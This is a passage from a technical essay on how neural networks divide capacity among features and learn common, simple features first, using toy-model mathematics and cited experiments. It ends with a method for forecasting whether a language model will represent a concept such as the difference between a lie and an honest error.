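with everything else about the matrix, such as the lengths of the directions, already set to its best value. The quantity that matters is the marginal value of capacity, −∂*L*/∂*Cᵢ*, which is how fast the loss falls as feature *i* gets more. As with bits in reverse water-filling, moving capacity to where it is worth more lowers the loss until all partly represented features have the same marginal value, μ. A feature stays at zero if even its first sliver of capacity is worth less than μ, and it fills a whole dimension if its last sliver is still worth more.

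This μ plays the role of the forecast's threshold *t*, as the water level did. Unlike a component of a Gaussian signal, which can always use more bits, a feature can't use more than one dimension, so any surplus goes to features further down the ranking.

The argument assumes only that more capacity never raises the loss and that some matrix can achieve every allocation within the limits. Giving features partial shares of capacity can be optimal if each additional amount a feature receives reduces the loss by less than the one before. If each additional amount reduces the loss by more, every feature gets either full capacity or none.

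### The thresholds in a quadratic model

To calculate the thresholds, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose target output is a sum of squares, *y* = Σ *vᵢxᵢ*², where *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *xᵢ*. Each of the network's *D* neurons squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis *k*, which for such inputs is the average of *x*⁴. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is present with probability *p*, and its values when present are uniformly distributed around zero, then *k* = 9/(5*p*). A kurtosis of 10 then corresponds to a feature present 18% of the time, and 100 to one present 1.8% of the time.

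With *nᵢ* for the squared length of *Wᵢ*, the expected loss is

*L* = (*k* − 1) Σ (*nᵢ* − *vᵢ*)² + 2 Σ *nᵢ*² (1/*Cᵢ* − 1).

The left-hand sum is the error in the size of each feature's contribution. The right-hand sum is interference from products of two different inputs, which should not appear in the answer. Higher kurtosis gives the left-hand sum more weight, so it becomes more worthwhile to accept some interference in order to reduce that error.

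The marginal value of capacity works out as 2(*nᵢ*/*Cᵢ*)². When each length has its best value for the capacity available,

*nᵢ*/*Cᵢ* = (*k* − 1)*vᵢ* / ((*k* − 3)*Cᵢ* + 2).

For *k* above 3 this ratio falls as *Cᵢ* grows, so returns diminish. Let λ be the value of the ratio that all partly represented features share, which makes μ equal to 2λ². Setting *Cᵢ* to 0 and then to 1 gives the two thresholds. The network ignores a feature if

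*vᵢ* < 2λ/(*k* − 1)

and gives it a full dimension if *vᵢ* > λ. In between, the feature's capacity is

*Cᵢ* = ((*k* − 1)*vᵢ*/λ − 2) / (*k* − 3).

If *k* is 3 or less, there is no middle range, and the *D* features with the largest coefficients each get one dimension. For the uniform features above, *k* is 3 or less when they are present at least 60% of the time.

The multiplier λ depends on the other features' coefficients, because the capacities must add up to *D*. Suppose six features share three dimensions, and five of them have a coefficient of 1. While the network ignores the sixth, the other five get 0.6 of a dimension each. With *k* = 10, the capacity formula becomes 0.6 = (9/λ − 2)/7, so λ is about 1.45, and the network ignores the sixth feature if its coefficient is below 2 × 1.45/9, or about 0.32. With *k* = 100, λ is about 1.64 and the threshold drops to about 0.033. The sixth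 feature gets a full dimension if its coefficient is above about 1.88 when *k* is 10, or above about 2.43 when *k* is 100.

| Coefficient of the sixth feature | Its capacity, *k* = 10 | Its capacity, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 |

Rarer features thus spread capacity more evenly. The weakest feature gains a foothold, and the strongest loses its private dimension.

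These numbers come from the quadratic model. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with other activation functions on their task, they found the same overall pattern, with abrupt all-or-nothing transitions for common features and gradual ones for rare features. But in Elhage and colleagues' compression model, also with six features in three dimensions, a feature could still share dimensions even when its weight was orders of magnitude above the rest. The formula for when a feature gets a full dimension therefore doesn't hold even across toy models, although the general picture, in which relative importance and rarity determine whether the network drops a feature or makes it share, holds up better.

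### Two effects of rarity

The table shows only one effect of rarity. Because Scherlis and colleagues hold the variance of every input at 1, a feature that occurs less often has to be stronger when it occurs. Concepts in text don't work like that. A lie doesn't change the surrounding words more just because lies are uncommon. If a feature's strength when present stays the same, its variance falls in proportion to its frequency, and so does its coefficient *v* in the rescaled model. Rarity therefore makes sharing less harmful by raising *k*, but it also makes the feature less important on average by lowering *v*.

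Scherlis and colleagues don't combine the two effects, but their loss formula still holds if each feature has its own kurtosis, so it can be used to combine them. Suppose there are so many features that changing one barely changes λ. A feature that is present 18% of the time, with a coefficient *v* of 0.36λ, is above its threshold of 0.22λ and gets 0.18 of a dimension. If the feature becomes ten times rarer and is just as strong when present, its coefficient falls to 0.036λ, but its kurtosis rises to 100 and its threshold falls to 0.020λ. The network still represents it, with 0.016 of a dimension, and the squared length of its direction falls from 49% to 45% of the ideal value.

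In this model, then, rarity reduces a feature's share of capacity far more than its chance of being represented. This affects the rule *p* × *s* > *t* × *c*, because the capacity *c* that a feature needs may fall along with *p*. A forecaster who assigns every concept the same *c* would wrongly predict that many rare concepts are missing. Rarity still fully reduces a feature's chance of getting a private dimension, because the condition *v* > λ does not include kurtosis to offset it. But the calculation assumes perfect training and activations without noise, and a real network might not be able to learn or read a feature with a sixtieth of a dimension.

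### Telling a small share from a dropped feature

A feature can have a small share and still be represented. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reproduced the compression model. In its most extreme case, 160 equally weighted features competed for 20 dimensions, and each was absent 99% of the time. Every feature had a share of about 0.08, below the 0.1 threshold the paper used to flag features that might be missing. But the squared length of their directions averaged 1.40, above the value of 1 for a feature with its own dimension, and the network reconstructed its inputs with little error. The shares were small because each feature overlapped slightly with many others.

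Bal's printed formula for the share leaves out a normalising factor. With the usual definition, the figure would be about 0.11, just above the cut-off. The warning still holds, because 160 features in 20 dimensions can't have an average share above 0.125. Whether a share counts as low depends on how many features there are, so a test for dropped features also has to measure the length of each feature's direction.

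A network can also drop some features. Bal trained another network on 32 features in 8 dimensions, each absent 95% of the time, with each feature's weight 10% below the one before. The network kept the first 22 features and shrank the directions of the last 10 almost to nothing, so the cut-off was about a tenth of the largest weight.

### Superposition as lossy compression

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so nobody can calculate these capacities for it directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a substitute that starts from a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each dictionary entry activates over many inputs and divide by the total, which gives entry *i* a share *qᵢ*. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

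*F* = exp(−Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*).

Four entries with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one entry has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. For a layer with *N* neurons and an effective count of *F* features, the degree of superposition is *F*/*N*. When this ratio is above 1, features have to overlap, and Bereska and colleagues treat the resulting interference as the distortion of a lossy code.

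They also write the layer's task as a rate-distortion problem, in which task error is the distortion and the layer's width limits the rate. They do not solve this problem for a trained network, so this formulation gives no threshold for individual features.

Dimensions and bits are different units. As Shi and colleagues point out, a layer can distinguish only a limited number of states at a given precision, and rearranging the feature directions does not increase that number. Superposition works because sparse inputs contain less information. Recording which of 10,000 features are present takes roughly 100 bits if 10 are present, but 10,000 bits if each is present half the time.

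An experiment by Bereska and colleagues fits this explanation. They compressed small networks that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks that need the same features on nearly every input. The reversal network started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features. When they reduced its dimensions below that number, it lost one feature for each dimension removed and then failed at the task. It never represented more features than it had dimensions. By the same measure, however, one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, had thousands of effective features in an output of 512 dimensions.

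In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with known superposition. For real networks, its value depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks, not to count features. It also weights features by how strongly they activate, which may differ from how much they reduce the loss.

### Neurons that recur across large models

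In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of allocation to full-sized models. They studied Rosetta neurons, which respond similarly in independently trained networks. They ran two models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and kept each pair of neurons that were each other's closest match. Their language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters.

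Their explanation ranks features by importance and assumes that importance falls as a power of the rank *r*, so that *w_r* is proportional to *r*^−β, with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score *s_r*, which compares its signal in its best neuron with the interference there. The network then has to

maximise Σ *w_r* log(1 + *s_r*), subject to Σ *s_r* ≤ κ*N*,

where *N* is the number of neurons and κ a constant. An extra unit of isolation is worth *w_r*/(1 + *s_r*). Making this equal for all isolated features gives

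*s_r* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for ranks up to a cut-off *r*₀, and zero beyond it.

The cut-off grows only as *N*^(1/β). In this model, features can always be isolated further, so most of the extra capacity in a larger network goes to further isolating features near the top of the ranking.

The model predicts that larger networks have more Rosetta neurons, but that these make up a smaller fraction of the total. In both language and vision models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many neurons had three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. The model also predicts that Rosetta neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest still respond to a mix of features. Several measures of selectivity supported this. Larger Pythia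 models, all trained on the same text mixture, had more Rosetta neurons for specialised material such as code and mathematics. One of these neurons could pick out JavaScript almost perfectly from a collection of code in several languages.

If the exponents are right, isolating features ten times further down the ranking requires roughly 27 to 100 times as many neurons. But Dravid and colleagues assumed the ranking rather than measuring any feature's importance, so their results are better evidence for the shape of the allocation than for a forecast about any named concept. Falling beyond the cut-off is also less severe here than in the quadratic model, because the network may still represent the feature across many neurons, and a probe or an autoencoder might still find it.

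### What the toy models leave out

The features in these models are independent, but concepts in text are often correlated, as when deceit and secrecy turn up in the same passage. Shi and colleagues describe how such correlations change the geometry. Features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with almost no interference. Features that often occur together may need more separation, or they may end up with similar directions because each helps to reconstruct the other. In the second case, a network could represent a blend of two human concepts rather than either one cleanly, which no calculation based on the importance of each feature separately would predict.

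A toy model also receives its features ready-made. A language model receives only tokens, so it has to compute a concept such as whether a character is lying from other features, over several layers, before it can store it. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit for networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any arrangement of certain simple logical features. The number of features such a network can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially. A concept that would take little capacity to store may therefore still be missing because it takes too much to compute. Capacity is also harder to estimate in a network with many layers, because the network may use a concept in only a few of them and reuse the same dimensions for something else afterwards.

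The loss also affects how a network divides its capacity. In one of the experiments that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Trained on squared error, it handled half of them and dropped the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more, it spread its neurons over all 100. Language models train on neither of these losses, so whether they tend to drop marginal concepts or share capacity among them has to be measured.

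Finally, training may stop before a network reaches the optimal allocation. Bal gave a network 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent 99% of the time, about 82% of them still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The features were so rare that, at 1,500 steps, the network had seen too few examples of each to finish separating them.

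## Why gradient descent learns common and simple features first

Bal's 20-dimensional network had room for every feature and lacked only training. The same may be true of large language models for many concepts. Developers stop training after a fixed amount of text, and gradient descent learns some features long before others, so a feature can be missing from a finished model because training ended too soon. Forecasters who consider only capacity would overlook this.

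### The learning curve of a linear network

The order of learning can be calculated exactly for networks without activation functions. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a network that multiplies its input by one matrix to get its hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get its output. The paper splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into *modes*. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, and its strength *m* measures how strongly the two go together in the training data.

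Let *u* be the strength of a mode as the network has learned it so far. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start out small and suitably aligned, each mode develops independently:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*m* − *u*),

where the time constant *τ* depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the correction to each matrix is proportional to the weights in the other, and both are still close to zero. It slows again as *u* approaches *m*. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

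*u*(*t*) = *m* / (1 + (*m*/*u*₀ − 1) e^(−2*mt*/*τ*)),

which starts at *u*₀ and reaches half its final value at

*t* = (*τ*/2*m*) ln(*m*/*u*₀ − 1).

Suppose three modes have strengths of 4, 1 and 0.25, and the learned strength of each starts at 0.001. The table gives times in units of *τ* and learned strengths as a percentage of *m*.

| Strength of the mode | Time to reach half | Learned by time 5 | Learned by time 20 | Final value with two hidden units |
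|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 5% | 99% | 0% |

At time 5 the network has hardly begun to learn the weakest mode, although it could. The squared error has already fallen by 99.7%, so a developer watching the loss could reasonably stop there. Training time therefore sets its own threshold for how strong a mode must be to be learned, and longer training lowers it. Stopping at time 5 leaves every mode weaker than about 0.65 less than half learned, while stopping at time 10 lowers that cut-off to about 0.28.

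The last column of the table shows the capacity limit in the same model. Saxe and colleagues show that if the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the only stable outcome keeps the strongest modes and drops the rest. With two hidden units, the model never learns the weakest mode, however long it trains.

Real networks have activation functions, start from random weights and receive correlated inputs. In simulations, the formula approximated the learning curves of linear networks with random starting weights and of one nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues caution that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the theory to living things and their properties. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the one between birds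 and fish, so it forms a stronger mode and the network learns it earlier. In an older simulation, a nonlinear network had learned these distinctions in the same order.

### Orientation and hue in image networks

*Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this theory to explain why image networks are more sensitive to small changes in common inputs than in rare ones, as efficient coding predicts. The researchers tested three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs: VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer. They showed each network a striped patch, rotated it slightly and measured the squared change in each layer's activations. All three networks were most sensitive to the rotation when the stripes were near horizontal or vertical. These orientations are the most common in photographs and the ones people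 tell apart best. The effect was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random weights did not show it, and shuffling a trained network's weights removed it.

To test whether the photographs were responsible, Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on images rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity to diagonal orientations rose and sensitivity to horizontal and vertical ones fell, but some of the original peaks remained. The researchers traced these remaining peaks partly to architecture. Some networks pool activations over overlapping square regions, and the rectangular grid of these regions favours horizontal and vertical regardless of the training images.

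Hue gave a cleaner test, since a rectangular grid should have no effect on colour. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that occur more often in ImageNet. When the researchers shifted the hue of every pixel by 90 degrees and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match. They showed results from single networks rather than averages over repeated runs, so the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

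Benjamin and colleagues argue that limited learning can take the place of limited capacity in efficient coding. A network that learns common features first, and stops before it has finished learning, ends up more sensitive to them. The usual explanation for this pattern is a shortage of neurons or a limit imposed by noise. But these networks add no noise when they process an image, their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels, and networks like them can memorise millions of random examples.

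They showed this mathematically with a linear network that reconstructs small patches of photographs. Its layers are as wide as the input, and the perfect solution is to copy the patch, which would make the network equally sensitive to everything in it. The proof splits the patches into their principal components. If the network multiplies component *i* by *wᵢ*, its sensitivity to that component is *wᵢ*². For a network with *N* weight matrices and suitably aligned starting weights, gradient descent gives, up to a constant,

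d*wᵢ*/d*t* = *N* *Vᵢ* *wᵢ*^(2 − 2/*N*) (1 − *wᵢ*),

where *Vᵢ* is the variance of the component. (The paper calls this quantity a standard deviation, but its derivation uses an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is a variance.) Every *wᵢ* eventually approaches 1, but components with more variance get there sooner. At any finite time, the network is therefore more sensitive to them.

As in the quadratic model of capacity, a rare feature's variance is roughly proportional to its frequency. Other things being equal, the network therefore takes about ten times as long to learn a feature that is ten times rarer.

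The same argument applies to networks that learn from labels. If two features correlate equally well with the labels, the one with more variance is learned first, and a feature unrelated to the labels isn't learned. Benjamin and colleagues warn that the analysis cannot identify exactly which features a nonlinear network will learn first.

### Frequency counts beyond its effect on importance

The forecast ranks concepts by their importance, *p* × *s*. Another of Benjamin and colleagues' experiments suggests that this product does not fully predict what a network learns. They trained a nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 bins by orientation, and made some orientations more common than others. They then corrupted the labels of the common orientations more often, so that each orientation contributed the same total information about the labels. Although this made *p* × *s* equal for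 all orientations, the network still became more sensitive to the common ones.

Gradient descent may therefore learn the more frequent of two equally important concepts first. This puts concepts that matter a great deal, but only rarely, at a disadvantage. The experiment used a small network and a single visual property, so it doesn't show how large a correction a language model would need.

### Simple statistics first

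Complexity also affects the order in which networks learn features. One hypothesis is that they first learn to use averages, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more complicated patterns. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this by removing simple patterns from three image datasets. They made the average image the same for every class while changing individual images as little as possible. The images were still easy to recognise, but every type of network they tested learned more slowly and finished with a higher loss. Making networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't remove the difficulty, so a shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain it.

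The results were less clear when they also removed differences in how pairs of pixels vary together. Simple feedforward networks generally learned more slowly still. In two modern architectures, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell sharply and ended lower than on the original images. The editing had applied a different transformation to each class, which left clues to the label in more complex statistics. These clues prevent the experiment from being a clean test of the simplicity bias, but it does show that a network can train for a long time before it learns a complex feature that greatly reduces its loss.

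### Equally useful features that differ in difficulty

Researchers have built datasets that let them control separately how hard a feature is to learn and how well it predicts the label. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could decode colour from the trained network much better than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, the probe could decode shape better than texture. In some layers, the less decodable feature of the pair was even harder to decode than before training.

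The trained network always favoured the feature that a probe could read more easily from the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that analysing an untrained network could predict, with little compute, which features it will use after training. In a language model, this would presumably favour concepts with a characteristic vocabulary, because even random weights preserve a lot of information about which words are present.

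A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one that predicts the label better. In another experiment, the easy feature was a simple weighted sum of some inputs, and the hard feature required combining several others. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when the easy one agreed only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably read the hard feature only in networks that used it.

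In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this kind of ease *availability* and vary it separately from *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. One way they made a feature more available was to increase its size in the input. When a feature that was 85% predictive was 64 times larger than one that was 90% predictive, networks relied on the larger feature much more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in ResNet18 when the only difference was how much of the image each of two coloured objects covered.

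Using an approximation for very wide networks, Hermann and colleagues also derived that linear networks have no availability bias and networks with ReLUs do. Their derivation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) dropped that assumption and examined a different source of availability, the share of training examples that have the feature. They found that even linear networks learn the feature that most examples have faster, and that it still has more influence after training converges.

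For clusters of examples whose centres lie at right angles to one another, the converged network gives the feature of cluster *k* a weight of size

*πₖr* / (*v* + *πₖr*²),

where *πₖ* is the cluster's share of the examples, *r* the distance of its centre from the origin, and *v* the average variance within clusters. With *r* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, a cluster with 90% of the examples gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. If *v* is close to zero, both weights are close to 1. When the examples are spread out, the imbalance belongs to the solution that minimises the loss, so longer training does not remove it.

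In all these experiments, the features competed to predict the same label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, instead gave each feature its own output, so the network had to learn both. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to a later review of the experiment by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network had learned all of them.

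Learning order accounts for only part of the gap in how strongly a network represents easy and hard features. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It closed only when they also counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways and spread it over several intermediate results. The overall bias also had exceptions, such as a task in which ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

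A network can still make full use of a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction changed the network's answers about that feature but not its answers about the easy one. A researcher who examined only the largest sources of variation would have missed the hard feature.

### How language models learn to compare countries

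*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed this process in language models. The researchers asked models which of two countries is larger, along with eight similar questions about people, films, universities and US states. A model could answer by comparing the countries' areas, by choosing the country it had seen more often, or by always choosing the country in the same position in the question. At each stage of training, the researchers measured how much worse they could predict the model's answers if they ignored one of these strategies.

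They trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text plus a small proportion of sentences that stated correct comparisons. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the training data, the models first chose the more frequent country, then chose by position, and began to compare areas after about 2,500 steps. Choosing by frequency works to some extent because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (correlation 0.62 on logarithmic scales). With 1%, the models switched directly from choosing by frequency to comparing areas correctly within 1,000 steps. With 0.01% or none, they never progressed beyond choosing by position.

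Models trained on natural text selected to mention all countries about equally often had a much weaker frequency phase and learned the correct comparison sooner. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text alone. After nine billion tokens of training, frequency best explained the 32-billion-parameter model's answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions where the correct answer was the smaller or earlier item and choosing the more frequent one was usually wrong. The model seems to have learned which names were common before it learned what the question meant.

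### When longer training should help

The time account and the capacity account both predict that models will miss weak, rare features, so a missing concept does not distinguish them. They differ in what should recover the concept. If training stopped too early, more training on the same kind of text should recover it without any change to the network. If the network used its limited capacity for other features, more training should not recover the concept, but a wider network should.

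The capacity rule and the simplest linear model also predict different effects from removing other features. Under the capacity rule, removing strong competitors from the data frees capacity for weaker features. In the simplest linear model, each mode grows at its own rate, so removing the others has no effect on it. Making a concept more common in the training text should help the model learn it under both accounts, so this is a poor test of which one is right.

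Chan and colleagues conclude that models need a critical density of relevant examples, but the small models that saw 0.01% comparison sentences may have trained for too short a time. If learning time is inversely proportional to density, as the linear theory roughly implies, a model that needs 2,500 steps at 0.1% would need about 25,000 at 0.01%. Training ended after 7,560 steps. Continuing the run would show whether the density was too low or the training too short.

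The OLMo-2 models give better evidence for a capacity limit. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare countries' areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters still could not do so after about four trillion. The smallest model's final accuracy was 61%, below the 67% it had reached after five billion tokens. Larger models may also learn more from each token, so the smaller ones might have succeeded eventually, but they showed no sign of it after ten times as much text as the largest model needed. The smaller models may have lacked enough weights to store hundreds of countries' areas, rather than enough dimensions of activation space, which is the limit described by the capacity rule.

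Sometimes neither longer training nor a wider network will help. Once an easy feature predicts the label well, little error remains for the model to reduce by learning a harder one, and in Lim and colleagues' analysis the imbalance persists even at the optimum. A forecaster who sees no improvement from longer training therefore can't conclude that capacity was the limit without also trying a wider network. If that fails too, the next step is to add training examples in which the easy feature gives the wrong answer.

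## Making a forecast for a named concept

To forecast whether a model will represent, say, the difference between a lie and an honest error, someone has to put numbers into the rule *p* × *s* > *t* × *c*. No formula supplies them for a language model. The forecaster has to estimate the left side from text, and calibrate the right side on concepts whose outcome researchers have already measured. The work divides into seven steps:

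1. State the concept as a rule that sorts cases.
2. Estimate how often the distinction changes what text comes next.
3. Estimate the loss it saves each time.
4. Subtract what cheaper features already save.
5. Compare the remainder with reference concepts of known grade.
6. Add what post-training rewards.
7. Write down a probability for each grade.

Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly on facts and grammar. Combining the parts into a forecast for a safety concept is an extrapolation.

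### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Concept A matters once in 10,000 tokens, and a model that represents it saves 0.05 nats each time. Concept B matters once in a million tokens and saves 1 nat each time. Over a million tokens, A saves 5 nats and B saves 1, so A is worth five times as much.

Now suppose a substitute, such as a typical vocabulary that the model has learned anyway, supplies 90% of A's benefit. Representing A then adds only the other 10%, so it is worth half as much as B.

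| Per million tokens (invented) | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Times the distinction matters | 100 | 1 |
| Loss saved each time | 0.05 nats | 1 nat |
| Total saved | 5 nats | 1 nat |
| Already saved by a substitute | 4.5 nats | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.5 nats | 1 nat |

Suppose the forecaster has also measured ten reference concepts in a similar model. All four that save more than 2 nats per million tokens have their own directions, as do two of the four that save between 0.3 and 2 nats. Neither of the two below 0.3 does. After the subtraction, A and B both fall in the middle group, so the forecast for each starts at about 50%. Ten references are too few to justify giving A and B different forecasts based on the twofold difference between them. Without the subtraction, A would have been in the top group and looked almost certain to get a direction.

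If post-training graders also penalise replies that get A wrong, including in cases where the substitute fails, the forecaster might raise the chance that A has its own direction to 65%. The final forecast for A could then be 85% for decodable, 65% for dedicated and 45% for used. These percentages don't have to add up to 100%, because a concept can reach all three grades.

In the example, A and B need the same amount of capacity, *c*. But rarer concepts may need less, which favours B, while gradient descent may favour common ones, which favours A. Nobody knows which effect is larger in a language model, so reference concepts should resemble the target in frequency as well as in total value.

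### Counting facts that appear together

The best evidence that frequency predicts representation comes from a study of factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) started with 25 relations and dropped the one between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For the others, they counted how often each subject, such as France, appeared with its object, such as Paris. For two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they could reconstruct the training batches and count pairs that appeared in the same training sequence. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they counted pairs within whole documents.

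They then tested whether the model represents each relation linearly. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to turn its activations for the name into activations that predict "trumpet". This takes many layers, but for some relations a single linear map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) gives nearly the same result for every subject. Merullo and colleagues fitted one map per relation from eight examples. They used each map to edit one subject's activations so that the model should give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. A relation's *causality* score is the share of these edits that succeed. The score is closest to the grade "used", although it concerns a link between two things rather than a rule that sorts cases.

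Causality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subject-object pairs averaged at least about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to show this. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain any model with different frequencies, and they do not claim that frequency causes the linear structure.

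A model can also get the facts right for a relation that falls well below the threshold. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the average star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times. The causality score of its linear map for this relation was 44%. A forecast based on frequency would have predicted the low causality score but missed the model's high accuracy.

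For safety concepts, the more serious limitation is that the main analysis left out non-factual relations. Language models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" the way "France" leads to "Paris", so counting how often the two words appear together would not measure how often text expresses the association. In an appendix, Merullo and colleagues tried eight commonsense relations, such as that between a fruit and its outside colour. The correlation fell to 0.42, and they caution against treating these relations like the factual ones. Lying is even harder to count this way, because no fixed pair of words marks a lie.

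Many developers do not publish their training data, so a forecaster may have nothing to count. Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of the linear maps to predict how often a term appeared in training. They fitted the predictor on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of objects, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for guessing the average. Estimates of how often two terms appeared together, the counts that best predicted causality, were barely better than guessing the average, so this method is a weak replacement for access to the data.

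### Why the frequency of a name is a poor guide

One shortcut is to count how often the concept's name appears in training data. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested something close to this on criteria that people use to judge writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. For each of 1,270 criteria, they fitted a curve of how well models handle the criterion against the models' general capability, and took the curve's midpoint as the criterion's onset. To measure exposure, they counted how often each word and word pair in the criterion's name appears in Dolma, a public training corpus, and averaged the logarithms of those counts.

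If frequent names made concepts easier to acquire, criteria with higher exposure would have earlier onsets, giving a negative correlation. The pooled correlation was +0.033 (95% interval −0.022 to +0.088). The correlation was positive in creative writing and humour, and negative in press releases. Models acquired "active voice" late, although its terms are very common, with a geometric mean of about 18 million appearances.

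Spangher and colleagues also ran a narrower test on 37 criteria. For each of these, they could estimate how capable a model must be to apply the criterion from its name alone. Before running any query, they decided that a correlation of −0.35 or lower in both model families, with an interval entirely below zero, would support the frequency hypothesis. None of the 12 versions of the analysis met this standard.

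These results are compatible with those of Merullo and colleagues, who counted pairs and examined activations within individual models. Spangher and colleagues counted names in Dolma, which was only a stand-in for the models' own training data, and compared the behaviour of different models. They call name frequency a coarse proxy because it mixes how common a concept is with how common its words are. Merullo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since single terms predicted causality less well than pairs did.

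A forecaster can instead count cases of the concept. A novel can describe a lie without using "lie" or "deceive", so this requires a sample of passages that readers or a model have sorted using the rule from step 1. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a report card for training data with two measures of harmful content. One counts harmful phrases per million tokens in several categories, and shares some weaknesses with counting names. The other gives the distribution of safety scores for a sample of web text, which is closer to counting cases.

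Even with a good count of cases, the forecaster will overestimate *p* by counting every token in each passage. A 500-token scene may contain a lie that affects only the few words in which another character finds out. The forecaster needs the number of predictions that would change if the lie were an honest error.

The rule also has to be clear enough for people to apply consistently. Spangher and colleagues found published measurements of human agreement for 679 of their criteria, excluding the 65 on which models had stopped improving at a low level. Agreement was low for 53% of the 679, usually meaning below 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The true share may be lower, because many of the measurements covered something broader than the criterion, such as whether a whole story is good. If readers cannot agree on which passages contain a lie, the forecaster cannot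 count them reliably, and a later probe will lack consistent labels.

### Total examples or share of the data

Merullo and colleagues give their thresholds as total counts, while *p* is a share of the training data. Relations above the threshold had high causality whether the model was trained on 41 billion tokens or two trillion. This fits the account in which a concept needs a certain amount of training, because the share would matter more if capacity were the main limit.

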